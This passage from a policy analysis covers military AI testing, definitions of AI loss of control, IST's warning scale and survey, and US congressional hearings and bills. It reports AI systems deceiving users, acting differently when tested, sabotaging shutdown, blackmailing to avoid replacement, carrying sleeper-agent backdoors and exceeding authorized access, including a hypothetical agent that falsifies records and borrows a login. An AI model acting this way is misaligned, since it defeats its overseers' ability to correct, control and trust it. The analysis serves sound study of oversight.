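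Some models can also tell when they are in a test. In some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in one, up from less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. That undermines the assumption that a system behaves the same in testing and in use. CNAS also cites deception by OpenAI's GPT-5 in conversations that resembled real use. This evidence makes it harder to dismiss the whole subject as speculative, as Khlaaf and West did in April 2025. CNAS acknowledges that the worst behavior so far has come from contrived experiments.

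This reply shows that reliability tests are not enough, but it doesn't weaken the case against deploying models that fail them. If a model can behave well only while someone is testing it, the Pentagon has even less evidence that the model meets a threshold.

Reliability standards also do nothing to prevent misuse. A model that gives correct chemistry answers 99.99% of the time might meet such a standard and still be very useful to a terrorist. Khlaaf and West accept that tests of dangerous capabilities can be constructive, but say they cannot replace showing that a system is safe in a particular use. The government needs both kinds of test because they measure different things.

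Khlaaf and West criticize Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, but he has since used the reliability argument himself. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he objected to fully autonomous weapons because frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough". Khlaaf called Anthropic's position "safety theater". She argued that models too unreliable to choose targets alone are also too unreliable to recommend targets to people who will probably accept the recommendation.

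That conclusion depends on how carefully people check. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of targets. A reviewer who catches four in five of those errors leaves 2% of targets wrong, while one who catches one in ten leaves 9% wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation, which found that people reviewing the output of Lavender, an Israeli system with an estimated error rate of 10%, spent about 20 seconds on each person. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. Khlaaf is probably right about reviews that quick, but a slower review with independent evidence could make the same model much safer to use.

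### Tests that both camps want

Hamza Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, but the tests he and Jordan Kane propose are close to what Khlaaf and West want. Kane and Chaudhry want independent centers to use classified data from real operations to measure how accurately a system recognizes targets. The centers would also try to make each new version fail, and study how well operators catch its mistakes at wartime speed. The Pentagon currently relies heavily on tests vendors supply. CNAS likewise wants evaluators who do not depend on developers' claims, and CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* compares untested AI to a fighter jet that has never been test-flown.

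The two camps would still disagree about what counts as a pass. Kane and Chaudhry would compare the model with human analysts. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a safety standard because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. The analysts in the 2024 tests were wrong 16% of the time, so a model that matched them would pass the comparison but fail to meet even the weakest integrity level, which allows 10%. But a targeting process has other safeguards, including legal review, just as the reactor had a second shutdown system. A threshold for the whole process would be more useful than one for the model alone, and it would have to account for safeguards that fail when people are rushed.

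They also hope for different results. Kane and Chaudhry say that testing would speed up AI adoption because commanders use equipment they trust, while Khlaaf and West expect proper tests to keep many current models out of combat. An official can support the tests without deciding which prediction is right.

Congress has accepted part of this shared argument. Its defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provided for a place to test military AI, a team to evaluate it and a committee to oversee it. By August 2026, the deadlines for all three had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of them.

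## How security analysts define and assess loss of control

A model can pass its reliability tests and still do something its operators never authorized. In the worst case, the operators may be unable to stop it. Safety researchers have discussed loss of control for decades. Since 2025, analysts at RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) have tried to make it a problem defense officials can plan for, while researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have asked whether American defenses can cope with powerful AI at all.

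### How a disobedient program becomes a security threat

The argument starts from the premise that AI systems may act outside their authority. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for IST, collects examples. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely told the user that the data was unrecoverable. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions made sabotage rarer but did not eliminate it in every model.

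Stronger evidence came in July and August 2026, when frontier models broke out of their set limits and acted against real computer systems in several incidents, as Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI and the Future of National Security*. The best-known incident involved OpenAI's models and the AI platform Hugging Face. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) used it to argue for stronger federal oversight. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, also carried the article on its website, so by then the argument had spread well beyond safety groups.

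The argument also requires that such systems be able to reach something important. A June 2026 presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to bring frontier models to troops and intelligence analysts faster and to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons. Companies that run power or water systems may be more cautious, but an AI agent that is good at hacking could reach equipment that nobody had installed it on.

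Another premise is that deterrence and attribution rely on the adversary being human. Governments deter an enemy by threatening something its leaders value. An AI agent has no cities or troops to lose, and its goals may be unknown.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe how people handled this problem in a RAND exercise. They ran the same two-hour scenario four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all, 17 of them current or former government officials. The participants played the president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were taking over factories around the world.

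In the first round, nobody knew who had attacked. The players wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if it was China, but they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks if it was a rogue AI. A president who wrongly blamed China could start a war with the country whose help the United States most needed.

Chinese help is needed because of the last premise, that one state's failure can harm others. An AI agent that escapes from an American or Chinese laboratory can copy itself to computers in the other country. Hendrycks and colleagues had used the same premise to argue that rivals would sabotage each other's projects, but in the RAND exercise it was a reason to cooperate.

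Smith and colleagues wrote the escape into the scenario and deliberately emphasized loss of control, so the exercise is not evidence that any of this is likely. RAND paid for the work partly with gifts from funders who worry about AI catastrophes, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, though it says donors do not influence its findings. The exercise is better evidence that the government is unprepared. The players had no list of equipment to disconnect first, no quick way to analyze a hostile AI system and no response plan. But they identified precautions that would help no matter who the attacker was, such as better defenses for critical infrastructure and military communications.

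### What counts as losing control

RAND's Jim Mitre presented loss of control to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 as part of a larger set of dangers. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, argued that AGI might produce:

- a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back
- a wider shift in the balance of power, which would favor countries that adopt AGI well
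- expert help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons
- "artificial entities", AI systems independent enough to count as actors in world politics
- instability, as countries race for AGI and misjudge each other

Mitre treats loss of control as the extreme form of the fourth problem. In this scenario, an AGI resists people's attempts to turn it off because it could not pursue its objectives once off. This definition is narrow because it requires both AGI and resistance to shutdown.

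Writing for IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which an AI system has diverged so far from its authorized limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. The system does not have to be an AGI or resist anyone. A trading program that bankrupted a bank in four seconds could qualify if nobody could undo the trades.

Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), all of Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* that current American defense programmes predate capable machine intelligence and cannot preserve national security by themselves. According to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*, they see a precedent in the first years of the atomic bomb, which the United States could not manage without building new security institutions. Their main worry is strategic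 surprise, which could happen even if every AI system obeyed its operators, because a rival might adapt faster.

The deleted database shows how much the definitions differ. Deleting it was not a loss of control by Mitre's definition, because the assistant was not an AGI and did not resist being turned off. It was not one by IST's definition either, because people discovered the deception and contained the damage. But it might qualify under a bipartisan Senate bill of September 2025, whose definition includes acting contrary to human instructions. A lost company database hardly matters for the purposes of the Los Alamos paper. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) similarly complains that policymakers have to act without a shared understanding of the term.

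IST's definition also fits poorly with one of IST's own concerns. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that people may gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they can't take those decisions back, much as Soviet citizens ceded more and more control to the Communist Party. But staff could become helpless without a system that had never exceeded its authority, and by IST's definition they would not have lost control of it.

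### IST's warning scale

To make loss of control easier to monitor, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapted "indications and warning", a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop movements. In this method, an indicator is something to watch for, such as trucks gathering near a border, and an indication is evidence that it is happening.

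The framework grew out of four closed meetings in 2025 with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts. Steven Kelly, one of its authors, had been a senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Council. The experts who advised on it included Buck Shlegeris and Fabien Roger, safety researchers known for their work on keeping control of AI systems that may be trying to subvert it. They settled on seven indicators:

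- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction
- acquiring money, access or other resources without permission
- goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- drift, a gradual decline in good behavior as people use and update the system

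The indicators feed into a scale with six levels.

| Level | What analysts would see |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators in one system, or behavior that is becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
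| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections have failed, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Suppose an AI agent orders spare parts for an air base, with instructions to keep 90% of the aircraft ready to fly. It marks overdue inspections as complete. When a manager refuses a purchase, the agent uses another employee's login to place the order. An auditor notices after nine days. Technicians then cut off the agent's access and restore the records from a backup, and no aircraft crashes.

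This would be at least Level 2 because it is an isolated incident in real use. The false records are deception and the borrowed login is unauthorized access, and two indicators in one system make it Level 3, which is probably the best fit. But an analyst could argue for Level 4 because the agent concealed what it was doing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not make clear whether one sign of a level is enough or several must occur together.

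The same ambiguity affects their own evidence. They associate the deleted database with deception, self-preservation and scheming, and three indicators in one case are a sign of Level 4. Yet they call the incident isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2. The ambiguity arises partly because the indicators overlap, so a system that hides a mistake can trigger three of them at once.

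Tkeshelashvili and colleagues declined to say which level the world had reached in February 2026, but their examples from real use already ruled out Levels 0 and 1. The incidents of that summer are harder to classify. They involved models from several developers, which suggests Level 3, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases happened while the companies were evaluating their models. The scale treats indications in controlled tests as the least worrying kind and does not clearly cover tests whose effects reach other people's computers.

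The terrorism alerts that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite as a model help security staff decide how much protection to put in place. Their AI scale describes each level but has no guidance on what a company or agency should do once AI reaches that level. They promised practical advice in later publications, and acknowledged that by Level 4 the dangerous systems might already be in wide use.

The framework also covers some harms outside national security. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worry about poor or unstable countries, where nobody may be checking what an AI system does. Their example is an aid programme whose AI system learns to deliver supplies quickly by neglecting people who are hard to reach.

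### Who answered IST's survey

IST then surveyed 111 people who work in national security between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The survey had more than 70 questions on AI timelines, loss of control, warfare and policy. Everyone answered the general sections, and smaller groups with relevant expertise also answered sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They offered $150 for a survey that took 30 to 50 minutes. Most people answered online, but 16 answered in an interview. About 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, former senior political appointees and intelligence officials.

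The interviewees were well informed but not representative of their profession. About 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who worry about AI were probably more likely to accept an invitation. In the foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, suggest that the sample was large enough to avoid being overly biased, but a larger sample from the same networks would have the same bias. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues are more careful, warning that the sample probably overrepresents people interested in these risks. They also note that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor the first ones, and that some interviewees may have given answers they thought sounded responsible.

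The Future of Life Institute, which had asked the White House for a moratorium on uncontrollable AI, supported the survey and was a partner in the project. It had an interest in showing that security professionals share its fears, and its involvement may have influenced the choice of questions. That does not mean the results are wrong. IST's policy is that funders do not determine its conclusions. Two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, a separate organization, and the report explains how they recruited people and cleaned the data. How IST found its respondents is a bigger reason for caution than who supported the work.

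### Timelines and the chance of catastrophe

The median respondent expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all fields by 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for AI far beyond human ability was 2038, though 20 people said that would never happen. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that these dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but this is only modest confirmation because people who work on AI policy may have read the same forecasts. Some people also had trouble with the format, which required an early, a middle and a late date, and 17 gave dates that were out of order in a way the researchers could not fix.

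Survey respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. Estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

Respondents considered catastrophe much less likely. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than ten million people before 2050. Most gave lower figures, commonly between 1% and 5%, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%.

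The two sets of answers are compatible only if most respondents think a loss of control would probably not be catastrophic. Someone who gives a 33% chance of AI operating outside human control and a 3% chance of catastrophe must believe that at least ten in eleven such losses would not kill ten million people. Respondents may have had quite different events in mind, from an agent that briefly ignores its instructions to one that nobody can ever turn off, so the 33% figure is hard to interpret without a stated level of severity.

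Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. About 35% of respondents said less than 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

Only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk they expected and the risk they would accept. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of people.

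| Expected risk compared with acceptable risk | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower | 39% | 22 |

The survey's most striking figure, the 61% who put the risk at or above their own limit, combines the top two rows. Shanahan and Reiner describe this group as "a majority of respondents", but it is 34 people out of 111. The middle row is ambiguous because the answers were ranges. Someone who expects a 2% risk and would accept 4% might choose the same range for both. The survey is stronger evidence that 25 experienced people think the country is running a greater risk than it should, and that about half the sample could not or would not make the comparison.

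### Would anyone see it coming?

According to Shanahan and Reiner, experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time. But the survey respondents were answering a slightly different question, whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, and they split evenly, with 39% confident and 39% skeptical. Signs that AGI is coming might not warn of a loss of control, since a company could announce its AGI months in advance and then lose control of it overnight.

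In the written comments, some respondents expected warning signs but doubted that anyone would be ready to act on them. Others feared that oversight would erode slowly as organizations forgot what they had handed over to AI and staff lost the skills to take it back. This might never produce an alarming incident. Respondents agreed more readily that the government had no process for deciding what to do about a warning sign.

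In a survey, 42 people, mostly cybersecurity experts, also considered whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace. None was highly confident, and 28% were somewhat confident. About 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, while 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built. That last answer is sensible, and it suggests that design rules would be more useful than a general estimate of the odds of regaining control. The survey closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

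Respondents worried more about misuse by adversaries than about loss of control. When they ranked the three greatest threats from AI to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI. Advocates can still get this audience's attention more easily by talking about terrorists and hackers.

Despite their fears, only 29% of respondents preferred speed to safety, while 32% preferred safety and 38% wanted a balance. More than half (54%) expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 61% wanted arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons. Just 10% would give priority to the highly autonomous, general-purpose systems that the leading companies are building. Almost everyone (96%) wanted people to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. A ban on AI in mass surveillance had the least support of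 the proposed red lines, at 52%.

### Is the danger too speculative?

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conceded that there was hard evidence of AI's potential for misuse, but not yet of its potential for loss of control. They argued that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. But they did not estimate the chance, so the argument works only for people who already find 5% plausible.

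Several survey respondents thought AGI and superintelligence were poor guides for policy. Some suspected companies of adjusting the definitions to attract investors. This is a fair objection to planning around a date for AGI. It also applies to Mitre's definition, which depends on AGI, but much less to IST's framework, which covers language models and the agents people build with them.

The incidents of summer 2026 make it much harder to dismiss loss of control altogether. Models exceeded their authority and affected outsiders, which is only hypothetical in the air base example. But the incidents did not show that operators could no longer stop a model or undo what it had done. An official can therefore consider the early stages of the argument established and still regard the RAND scenario, in which AI agents seize factories around the world, as a guess about much more capable systems.

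### Malfunction or intent

Indications and warning is a method for studying enemies, and the US military defines an indicator partly as information about an adversary's intentions. Some of IST's indicators, such as scheming and deception, also suggest intent, but others are closer to ordinary faults. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Few officials would regard insecure code as a step toward losing control of AI, but enough such faults could raise the warning level even if no system had resisted its operators.

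As Gladstone AI had argued, a capable system with the wrong goal can be dangerous without malice. Operators would have to shut it down whether or not it was malicious, but the cause still matters afterward. Engineers can correct an ordinary fault and test the system again, but if the model was hiding its aims, a clean test result is much less reassuring. It also matters who gave the instructions and what they said. In their September report, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask what the test prompts in the summer's incidents told the models to do, because a model that follows a carelessly written order presents a different problem from one that ignores a clear order. IST's scale combines the behavior, its likely cause and the damage in a single number. Analysts could avoid some of the confusion by recording them separately.

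### Agencies that adopt what they fear

Security agencies may themselves make a loss of control more likely. Mitre urged the government to give military operators AI systems to experiment with and to look for paths to a wonder weapon. He also wanted contingency plans for a loss of control. These requests conflict if experiments quickly become deployments. NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) reports his more general warning that progress on one of the five dangers could make another worse.

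Avoiding the technology would also be risky. Survey respondents complained that the government lacked technical staff and could not independently check what AI companies told it. Officials who have never used a frontier model are unlikely to notice when one behaves strangely. But they can learn a good deal by using one on an isolated network, without giving it authority over weapons, supplies or communications.

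Emergency powers have similar drawbacks. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a way to shut down infected robots, vehicles and industrial equipment. Private companies own much of this equipment, and some of it comes from abroad. In two of the four sessions, the players worried about how built-in shutdown switches would affect security and civil rights. If officials had a switch that could stop every delivery robot in a city, an attacker could exploit it, and a government could use it for purposes other than stopping infected machines.

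The survey suggests that people inside these agencies feel pressure both to adopt AI quickly and to keep it under control. Their most common concern about military AI, which 62% ranked in their top three, was that it would speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. When IST asked what was holding back the military's use of AI, about a quarter of the answers cited slow purchasing.

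## Loss of control in Congress, from hearings to bills

On 25 June 2025, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The chairman, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, opened by describing a new Cold War with AI at its center. The committee's senior Democrat later played a clip from *The Matrix*, and members of both parties then asked about AI systems that nobody controls. The committee discussed loss of control as part of an argument about China, but by late 2026 members of Congress were writing it into bills that had much less to do with China.

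### From Beijing to *The Matrix*

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's transcript *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois said a film clip showed the last of humankind fighting a rogue AI army. He then warned that China was trying to dominate artificial general intelligence, which "will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". These dangers differ because the machines in the film obey nobody, while a Chinese surveillance system would obey the Chinese government. Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe, and that he was working on an AGI Safety Act to require such systems to follow human values and the laws that apply to people.

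Mark Beall, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, testified for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. He told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted to win partly through "deregulation and acceleration". The other was the race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of what they built. This division let him support the pursuit of American dominance and warn about loss of control in the same testimony. He asked Congress for a classified programme to test AI systems for loss of control and weaponization. He also wanted narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

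Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. He described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some trials it threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark stressed that this was an extreme test, that nobody had seen such behavior in real use, and that other companies' models did similar things. He concluded that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China".

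The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. He was more worried that fear would make Americans slow down. His concern about AI making decisions was that Chinese commanders might trust an algorithm's plan and start a war they could not win.

### Dunn, Moran and Tokuda

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, had read about the blackmail experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies do this kind of research and publish it, whereas the public would not hear about such behavior in a Chinese model. Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark replied that Anthropic had shown how a developer could build in such a "sleeper agent." He added that checking a single model for one would take an Anthropic team about a month, and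 Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

Dunn began by discussing an American model that had disobeyed its developers, but ended by discussing whether a Chinese model might secretly follow its developers' instructions. The second problem is sabotage, which the committee already knew how to discuss.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark said there had been no tradeoff so far, comparing AI safety to the seat belts and airbags that help sell cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety "absolutely" could slow it down. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later asked Clark whether high-risk AI should face mandatory outside checks. Clark's answer is hard to reconcile with his earlier one about seat belts. He said the question illustrated the challenge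 of weighing safety against moving quickly, and that it was too early to decide because the tests did not exist yet.

Nathaniel Moran of Texas began with a standard Republican position, that American innovators would win if the government got out of their way. But he also expected AI systems to start doing their own research soon, sometimes in ways people couldn't control, and he asked how the United States could benefit from this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark said that if a model occasionally attempts blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor.

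Moran then asked what red line China must not cross. Beall placed it at an AGI-level system that can build its successors, and said the US government should be testing systems by that point. This limit made just as much sense for American companies as for China. Moran "absolutely" agreed with Beall, and added that the United States had to win the race.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what would happen if China or Russia lost control of an advanced system, and whether the consequences would be global no matter how careful Americans were. She also asked whether any country, including the United States, might accidentally create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she requested written answers, and no witness replied at the hearing.

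The table sorts the main positions by what each speaker wanted to do about dangerous AI.

| Speaker | Win | Slow down or regulate | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi | Stop China from dominating AGI | Hold back any system until it is safe | |
| Beall | Win the commercial race | Test for loss of control | Narrow talks with China on superintelligence |
| Clark | Build powerful AI in America, where companies can manage the danger | Fund government testing, voluntary for now | |
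| Mahnken | Don't let fear slow American companies | | Agree on norms with allies first |
| Moran | Stop China from automating AI research | Accept Beall's red line | |
| Seth Moulton, Massachusetts Democrat | Lead, because it is hard to set rules from behind | Federal guardrails | An agreement like the Geneva Conventions |

Nobody listed in the table thought the danger was a reason to give up the race. Moulton was thinking more about autonomous weapons than about systems that escape control.

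### Could American companies manage it?

Clark's distinction between home and China was the strongest argument for treating loss of control as a reason to win, but the evidence for it was thin. Clark (2025) reported in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that DeepSeek's updated R1 model refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude 4 models refused 12 and 13. The difference is real, although the Claude models also answered about half of the questions. But it concerns safeguards against misuse, and a model that refuses dangerous questions might still resist being turned off.

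Another Anthropic test, closer to what Moran had asked about, measured how much a model could speed up the training of another AI model. The updated R1 achieved a median speedup of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced human engineer. On this test, the American model was much closer to Beall's red line than the Chinese one.

When Clark told Dunn not to worry, he was relying on companies to look for bad behavior and publish what they found. By September 2026, several safety groups no longer trusted them to do this. ARI (2026) and other organizations wrote to Senate leaders that AI companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". That summer's incidents had involved models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which was also evidence against the idea that American companies had the problem under control.

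Even a perfect American record would not have answered Tokuda. If an AI system that escapes in China can harm Americans, it can do so whichever country is ahead. An American lead would help only if it persuaded China to stop or gave the United States a way to contain the escaped system. The witnesses did not explain how it would do either. Beall's proposal for narrow talks came closest to an answer, but he wanted talks only if very powerful and uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, which might leave little time to reach an agreement.

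Most of the bills that members and witnesses promoted at the hearing were about China. Moolenaar's bill would require advanced chips to report their location, and he and Krishnamoorthi were introducing another to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. Beall supported a bill to stop Chinese users from renting restricted chips through the cloud. Only Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act dealt mainly with uncontrolled AI.

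The hearing also covered harms other than security threats. Khanna and the Ohio Democrat Shontel Brown asked about lost jobs, and Clark recommended that companies share more data. Krishnamoorthi showed that DeepSeek would write a blog post promoting anorexia and that Claude refused to. He had also criticized a therapy chatbot that encouraged a teenager to get rid of his parents. In a hearing about China, though, the anorexia example served mainly as another reason to distrust Chinese AI.

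### What Congress passed

In December 2024, six months before the hearing, the Republican Mitt Romney, the Democrat Jack Reed and three other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a month before Trump made AI dominance national policy. The bill would have created a Commerce Department office to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. These are all forms of misuse, and the list did not include loss of control. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

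Three months after the hearing, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Loss of control, broadly defined, was one of its central concerns. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment or be fined at least $1 million a day. Clark had told Khanna that it was too early to decide on mandatory checks. Hawley and Blumenthal evidently disagreed, but Congress did not pass their bill.

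The provision that passed, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, was much milder. It told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI futures, led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee was to study where advanced AI was heading, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and recommend how the military should adopt and govern them. Its work was to include ways for people to override an AI system.

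This put into law the idea that the military should prepare for AI it might have trouble controlling. But the law only required the Pentagon to study and plan, and it placed no duty on the companies that build frontier models. The committee was also among the bodies that the Pentagon had failed to set up by August 2026, despite the legal requirement.

### The bills of summer 2026

On 23 July 2026, Moran and the California Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system able to cause catastrophic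 harm.

The Future of Life Institute asked the White House for automatic off-switches, without success. Sixteen months later, a Texas Republican was sponsoring a proposal for a switch that an official would have to decide to use. Both proposals have the same practical weakness, which is that a company can turn off its own computers but not necessarily a copy of the model running on someone else's.

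Moran is the clearest link between the hearing and this bill, but that doesn't prove that the testimony persuaded him. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident two days before he introduced the bill, and by then members had other reasons to worry.

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind the bill to put CAISI into law, introduced the FRONTIER Act the same day. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements vary with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Obernolte promised that the bill would also keep the United States ahead in AI. He had worked on it with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, and their June draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI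 draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

### Safety language returns

After the 2024 election, advocates had advised one another to talk about specific security dangers rather than extinction. In the September 2026 letter to the Senate, ARI, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the other signatories largely ignored that advice and wrote of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They mentioned national security, but relied mostly on the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and compared AI companies to other technology companies that had set their own rules. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, and the letter called for more protection for children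 who use chatbots. A letter confined to national security would probably have attracted fewer consumer and family groups.

The signatories wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to check every advanced developer, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. These demands are a useful benchmark for the bills that followed.

Some politicians used similar language. Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called this science fiction come to life. He cited Congress's failure to regulate social media as a reason to act. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks "and other AI harms", according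 to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim saw the company as abandoning its principles for its business interests. Clark's testimony suggests that Anthropic's position had changed less than Hashim thought, since in 2025 Clark supported government testing but put off the question of making it mandatory.

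### AI as nuclear material

The fullest security argument of late 2026 came from *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal circulating in Washington by mid-November. A reader can't tell from the document whether a member of Congress was behind it. It argues that the government should treat AI as it treats nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons, and makes three proposals.

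The first proposal would have federal agencies create a hazard scale for AI within six months, with levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would resemble the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities, each with its own safeguards, and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. The second would place federal examiners inside the leading AI companies with full access to their models, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work in their industries. Under the third, companies that sell AI for high-risk military or intelligence work would have to disclose known dangers, and could face penalties if they hid serious ones.

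The comparison works better for the examiners than for the scale. Officials can sort nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold and know a good deal about how each pathogen spreads, but nobody has a comparable measurement for loss of control. Beall told the House committee that building AI was more like alchemy than science. Tests may also mislead, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in use. Examiners could still check whether a company keeps good records, guards its models and responds to warning signs, even if nobody can say exactly how dangerous a model is.

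The proposal would limit examiners to national security and keep them out of content moderation and business decisions. That may reassure companies and Republicans. But an examiner with full access to a model would have no mandate to look for discrimination or harm to children.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major frontier AI proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared for Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which met one of the demands in the September letter.

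The table sets them beside the earlier measures.

| Measure | Danger | Duty | Agency | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats | Review of frontier models | Commerce | Expired |
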